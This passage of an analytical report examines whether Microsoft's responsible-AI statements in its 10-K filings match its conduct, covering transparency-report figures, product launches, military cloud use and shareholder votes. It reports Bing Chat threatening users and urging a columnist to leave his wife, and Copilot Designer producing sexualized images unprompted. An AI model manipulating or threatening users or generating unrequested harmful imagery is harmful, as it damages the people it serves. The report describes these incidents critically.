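The promise to pause is specific enough that a cautious lawyer would keep it out of a 10-K, because an investor could compare it with what Microsoft did when a model reached the threshold. But Microsoft does the ratings itself and decides whether the risk has been reduced enough, so it has plenty of room to conclude that no pause is necessary.

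### Which figures can an outsider check?

Microsoft has published a Responsible AI Transparency Report every year since 2024, after promising the US government in July 2023 that it would. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) was the second. These reports contain the numbers missing from Item 1. The table lists the main ones alongside those from the proxy statements.

| Figure | Where it appears | What an outsider can check |
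|---|---|---|
| Nearly 350 people work on responsible AI, 129 of them full time | 2023 proxy statement | Nothing directly |
| More than 400 people, over half of them full time | 2024 report | Nothing directly |
| 99% of employees completed training that covers responsible AI | 2024 report | Nothing directly |
| Nearly 300 sensitive-use cases in 2023 | 2024 report | Nothing directly |
| More than 450 sensitive-use reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | 2026 report | Nothing directly |
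| Nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, July 2025 to June 2026 | 2026 report | Which products came out, but not the reviews |
| 67 operations by the AI Red Team in 2024, and more than 100 in 2025 | 2025 and 2026 reports | Little |
| 33 transparency notes, which explain what a product can and cannot do | 2024 report | The notes themselves |
| Image safeguards 88% effective, then 96% | 2024 report and proxy statement | Partly, by repeating similar tests |
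| Certification under ISO 42001 | Microsoft's 2026 announcement | The certificates |

The AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, has expanded its work, and the number of sensitive-use reviews has also grown. Generative AI made up nearly 70% of sensitive-use cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024, and by 2026 Microsoft was reporting that over 30% involved agents. About 30% of the cases in the latest year came from staff who build custom systems for customers, which suggests that the review process reaches beyond Microsoft's standard products.

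Nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews in a year is about ten every working day. Some presumably concerned small features that needed little attention, but the total counts a ten-minute check the same as a month of testing, so growth in the number of reviews does not show that they are thorough. The total covers exactly Microsoft's fiscal year 2026, so the company could have included the same kind of figure in its 10-K.

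The test results for image safeguards come closer to measuring outcomes. An outside organization tested whether Microsoft Designer, an image generator, would produce problematic content. Microsoft told shareholders that the safeguards worked 88% of the time at first and 96% after it strengthened them. The failure rate therefore fell by two-thirds, from 12% to 4%. Another tester could run a similar test, but the percentage would depend heavily on the requests chosen, and Microsoft can change the product at any time.

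Microsoft is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. A customer can ask for the certificate and see which products it includes. The auditor checks whether the company has a proper system for managing AI and follows it, so a certified product can still give biased or harmful answers.

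Outsiders can also examine some of Microsoft's tools. By 2024 the company had released 30 responsible AI tools with more than 100 features. In 2026 it added ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns an organization's written rules for AI agents into repeatable tests. Anyone can run ASSERT and judge how well it works, but that would not show how thoroughly Microsoft tests its own agents.

Microsoft took on some legal risk when it gave shareholders the figure of 129 full-time staff in a proxy statement, because an SEC rule prohibits materially false or misleading statements in those documents. It risks less with the figures in its Transparency Reports, which are not SEC filings. Anti-fraud law can still apply to those reports, but investors would struggle to show that they relied on a count of reviews that Microsoft has never put in its 10-K.

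## Did Microsoft's conduct match the wording, and what do critics say?

A company's conduct contradicts its 10-K if it makes a statement in the filing false, or misleading on the date of filing. Few of the disputes over Microsoft's AI meet that test, because Item 1 contains few specific claims. The conduct in dispute can still disappoint a reader who took "responsibly" to mean thorough testing, or some control over how customers use the technology.

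### Bing Chat and the ethics team

Microsoft opened the chat version of Bing to its first users on February 7, 2023, less than six months before it filed the 10-K with the phrase "doing it responsibly." Within ten days the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, had threatened some users. It also told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model. On February 17 it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, then loosened those limits over the following weeks.

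Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist and a Microsoft shareholder, raised the launch at that December's annual meeting, complaining that the company had "raced forward" without proper guardrails although many investors had urged it to pause (Microsoft, 2023). In Microsoft's defense, it began with a limited group of users and acted within days of the first reports. But the trouble tended to come in conversations of 15 or more questions, which testers could easily have tried before the launch. The episode is disappointing, but it does not contradict the filing, because "responsibly" does not specify how much testing is enough.

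In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped designers apply the six principles to products. It had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. According to Platformer, an executive told staff during that reorganization that Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

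Microsoft replied that it still had the Office of Responsible AI and that more people were working on responsible AI than in earlier years. It later gave shareholders a figure of nearly 350 people, which is consistent with this reply, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison. Since Microsoft never mentioned the ethics team in Item 1, closing the team could not make the filing false. The executive's remark is more damaging because it is internal evidence of the company's priorities. But a company can hurry and still review its products properly, and the remark did not mention skipping reviews.

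### Copilot Designer and Recall

In the fiscal 2024 filing, Microsoft committed to ensuring that AI is "responsibly designed and built with safety and security from the outset." Two products from that fiscal year cast doubt on whether Microsoft did this from the outset.

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, began testing Copilot Designer, an image generator that used an OpenAI model, in his free time in December 2023. He told CNBC that it produced violent and sexualized images even when he requested neither. The prompt "car accident," for example, could produce sexualized images of women beside wrecked cars. Jones reported the problem inside the company, which referred him to OpenAI. When he published an open letter about it on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove the letter.

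In March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He asked the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Microsoft responded that it had internal channels for such concerns. Within days it blocked some of the requests he had identified, but it did not withdraw the product.

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella told employees to put security above all else. Recall takes frequent screenshots of a Windows PC so that its owner can search for anything that appeared on the screen. Security researchers who examined an early version found that it kept the text from those screenshots in a database that malicious software on the PC could read. On June 7 Microsoft said it would turn Recall off by default, encrypt the database and require users to prove their identity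 before opening it. A week later it removed Recall from the planned June 18 launch of its new PCs. It released the feature generally in April 2025.

Microsoft deserves credit for holding back a feature it had advertised heavily, and the delay kept the insecure design from most customers. But outsiders found the flaw, and the fixes were basic precautions for a product that records everything on a screen. Microsoft should have required them in its own review before announcing the feature.

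Microsoft knew about both products by the time it filed its 10-K at the end of July. Recall would have contradicted a claim that every AI product is secure from the outset, but Microsoft had stated only a commitment. Recall still comes closer to contradicting the filing than Copilot Designer, which had some filters from the start and is disputed over whether they were good enough.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

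The most serious dispute is over how a customer used Microsoft's technology. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, in an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The same investigation, in Ahram Online's *US giants supplied Israel with AI models*, put the military's data on Microsoft servers at more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, double the earlier amount. The rise in AI use may have started from a very low base, and neither figure is evidence of what the military used the technology for. Microsoft declined to comment.

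Three months later Microsoft published a statement that, according to the AP's report in Fortune, appeared to be its first public acknowledgment of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to the Israeli defense ministry. It said it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said its terms require customers to follow responsible AI practices such as human oversight.

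Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. The reviews therefore covered neither, and their finding of no evidence is weak because so much of the possible evidence was out of reach.

At the end of July, Microsoft filed its fiscal 2025 10-K, which included its commitment to "designing and deploying AI responsibly." On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), which summarized the report, sources said the unit had used the recordings to identify bombing targets and to blackmail people. The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used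 in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed the case as one in which AI had directly led to harm. The classification is based on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the ministry. He told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. He thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

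Those privacy commitments make the terms hard to enforce. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but Microsoft also promises customers that it will not look at their data in this sort of investigation. A hospital or a bank would want that promise, yet it means a customer can break the terms without Microsoft noticing, unless the misuse leaves traces in Microsoft's own records. In this case it left traces in the financial statements, internal documents and messages that the second investigation relied on, so the first review might have found the same evidence if the reviewers had known where to look.

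In June 2026 Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The factual findings had not changed since September. The company announced five steps, including better checks before it signs national security contracts and regular reviews of how its policies apply in conflict zones. It has also given employees a way to report misuse of its technology anonymously. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) noted that six months earlier shareholders had rejected a proposal for a report on the same subject.

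Access Now, Amnesty International and other rights groups had called on Microsoft in a joint letter to publish the findings in full. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that nobody had examined the military's data and that the summary left out staff departures at Microsoft Israel. A group of investors complained that the summary did not explain the methodology or address whether the military had used the recordings to choose targets. Their point about targets is fair, but the complaint about methodology is overstated, because the summary has a short section on methods. Microsoft also did not disclose how many subscriptions it disabled, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the military's business the decision affected.

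The later evidence undermined Microsoft's May statement much more than its 10-K. In May the company said it had found no sign that the ministry had broken its terms, and within five months it was cutting off services to enforce them. In Item 1 of the 10-K, Microsoft made no claim about military customers or about monitoring how customers use AI, and in the risk factors it warned that its efforts to prevent misuse might fail. The case is disappointing to a reader of the fiscal 2025 filing, but it doesn't contradict the filing. In July 2026, when Microsoft knew what its investigation had found, it repeated the sentence about deploying AI responsibly, and it could cite the suspension of services as evidence that it was sincere.

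### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders have put proposals about AI to a vote at every annual meeting since 2023, mostly asking for a report. The proposals are worded as requests, so even a majority vote would not force the board to act. Microsoft's board has opposed them, usually arguing that the company already publishes enough.

| Meeting | Subject of the proposed report | Votes in favor |
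|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Misinformation from generative AI | Rejected |
| 2024 | Misinformation from generative AI | Rejected |
| 2024 | Where Microsoft gets its AI training data | Rejected |
| 2024 | AI for oil and gas production | Rejected |
| 2025 | Human rights due diligence on customers' use of AI and cloud services | 26.34% |
| 2025 | Oversight of AI data usage | 13.36% |
| 2025 | AI for oil and gas production | 8.75% |
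| 2025 | Religious and political bias in generative AI | 0.69% |
| 2026 | Human rights due diligence, again | Vote due December 8 |

Novoselic spoke in 2023 in favor of the misinformation proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital. He argued that Microsoft could be liable for text its own AI generates, because the law that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts may not cover such text. He also dismissed Microsoft's existing reports as "principles and platitudes." Microsoft answered that it was a leader in fighting misinformation and planned to report more.

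In December 2024, Natasha Lamb of Arjuna again objected that Microsoft's reports were limited to principles (Microsoft, 2024, transcript). The objection was less fair by then because Microsoft had published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, though that report gave little evidence of whether the company's work had reduced misinformation.

Arguing for the training data proposal, a speaker from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, cited Recall and a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. Microsoft replied that it already explains how it obtains data lawfully and with respect for privacy.

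William Alpine, who presented the oil and gas proposal, made the more fundamental criticism that the six principles do not require anyone to assess damage to the climate. Microsoft had cited the principles when people objected to its work for oil companies, but an AI system that helps a company find more oil could satisfy all six. Microsoft also has separate principles for energy customers, under which it favors companies with net-zero commitments. Alpine objected that those commitments mostly leave out emissions from burning the oil and gas the companies sell. Microsoft replied that it had already published its principles on working with the industry. Alpine's criticism is about what Microsoft's commitments cover, so it does not make anything in the 10-K untrue.

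The human rights proposal got the most support of those in the table. It requested a report on how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, a page from an investor network's database. The investors' briefing *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* dates the filing to July 1, 2025, five weeks before *The Guardian*'s report. The board replied that Microsoft had a "longstanding robust" programme which outsiders had already evaluated, so another report was unnecessary (The National, 2025). This was hard to argue because, ten weeks earlier, the company had confirmed part of a newspaper's account that its first review had missed.

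Microsoft's official results (2025) show about 1.34 billion shares in favor. The original filers held only about $80 million in stock, so nearly all the support must have come from other shareholders, including some very large ones. The result was still ordinary for a shareholder proposal. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, used data from the vote-processing firm Broadridge to report average support of 27.9% across companies in 2026.

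The ADL, a Jewish civil rights organization, argued that the proposal's supporters had designed it to target Israel, and noted that Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had recommended voting against it. Some Jewish investors disagreed, including some who co-filed the 2026 version.

That version is on the ballot for December 8, 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement urging shareholders to support it, the filers now hold more than $300 million in stock. Besides their complaints about Gaza, they cite reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025, and that Microsoft supplied a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs. In the proposal, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, the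 filers argue that weak checks on customers have already led to employee protests, a boycott campaign and damage to Microsoft's reputation. Investors would normally regard these as business risks, whatever they think of the politics.

*Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by other investors, which concerns AI but not ethics. It alleges that Microsoft misled investors with overly optimistic claims about Copilot and its partnership with OpenAI. Investors can more easily link a fall in the share price to claims about a product's success than to a commitment to responsibility.

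### Outside ratings and the comparison with rivals

The best-known independent ratings of AI companies mostly leave Microsoft out, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index included it in May 2024. The index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how people use the model. Microsoft received 62 points, above the average of 58 and ahead of OpenAI (49) and Google (47).

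That score was for Phi-2, a small model that Microsoft built itself. Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's lower score was more relevant to most of Microsoft's customers. The December 2025 edition rated 13 companies, but not Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies on areas such as risk assessment and plans for controlling very capable systems. Neither of the index's two 2025 editions included Microsoft.

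These indices concentrate on companies that develop leading models, and for most of this period Microsoft mainly distributed other companies' models. The sampling is reasonable, but it leaves one of the largest sellers of AI without a recent score from either index. Such a score would have been better evidence of Microsoft's conduct than the statements in Item 1 or the individual incidents that critics cite.

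Without ratings, Microsoft's best defense is its record of giving up business. In 2020 it said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. In 2022, when it published the second version of the Standard, it began withdrawing tools meant to infer people's emotions from their faces. Publishing the Standard is also unusual. Like Microsoft, Google publishes a yearly report on responsible AI, but large AI companies rarely publish the detailed internal rules that their product teams must follow.

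The suspension of services in 2025 also belongs on this list. *The Guardian* called it the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war began. Microsoft acted late and suspended only some services, but the customer was an important government one. In its final summary, Microsoft cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If those reports are right, the decision cost Microsoft revenue and may not have protected anyone, which is a good argument for rules that apply to every cloud company.

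### Is Microsoft's text typical?

Research on AI in 10-Ks has focused on the risk factors. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many warnings were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found a steeper rise among the large companies in the S&P 500, from 12% disclosing a material AI risk in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

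Microsoft was well ahead of this trend, warning investors about flawed algorithms and biased data in its 10-K for fiscal 2018, when few other companies mentioned the subject. Its warnings are also more specific than the generic ones in the study, since they cover harmful content, human review and autonomous agents. In those warnings, Microsoft tells investors little about reducing the risks, which is more typical.

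Neither study measured how often companies promise in Item 1 to develop AI responsibly, so there is no good benchmark for Microsoft's commitments. The study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues does allow a rough comparison of how much detail companies give about handling AI risk. By that standard, the governance framework in Microsoft's 2024 filing was unusually informative, and the shorter passage that replaced it in 2025 is much closer to what other companies write.
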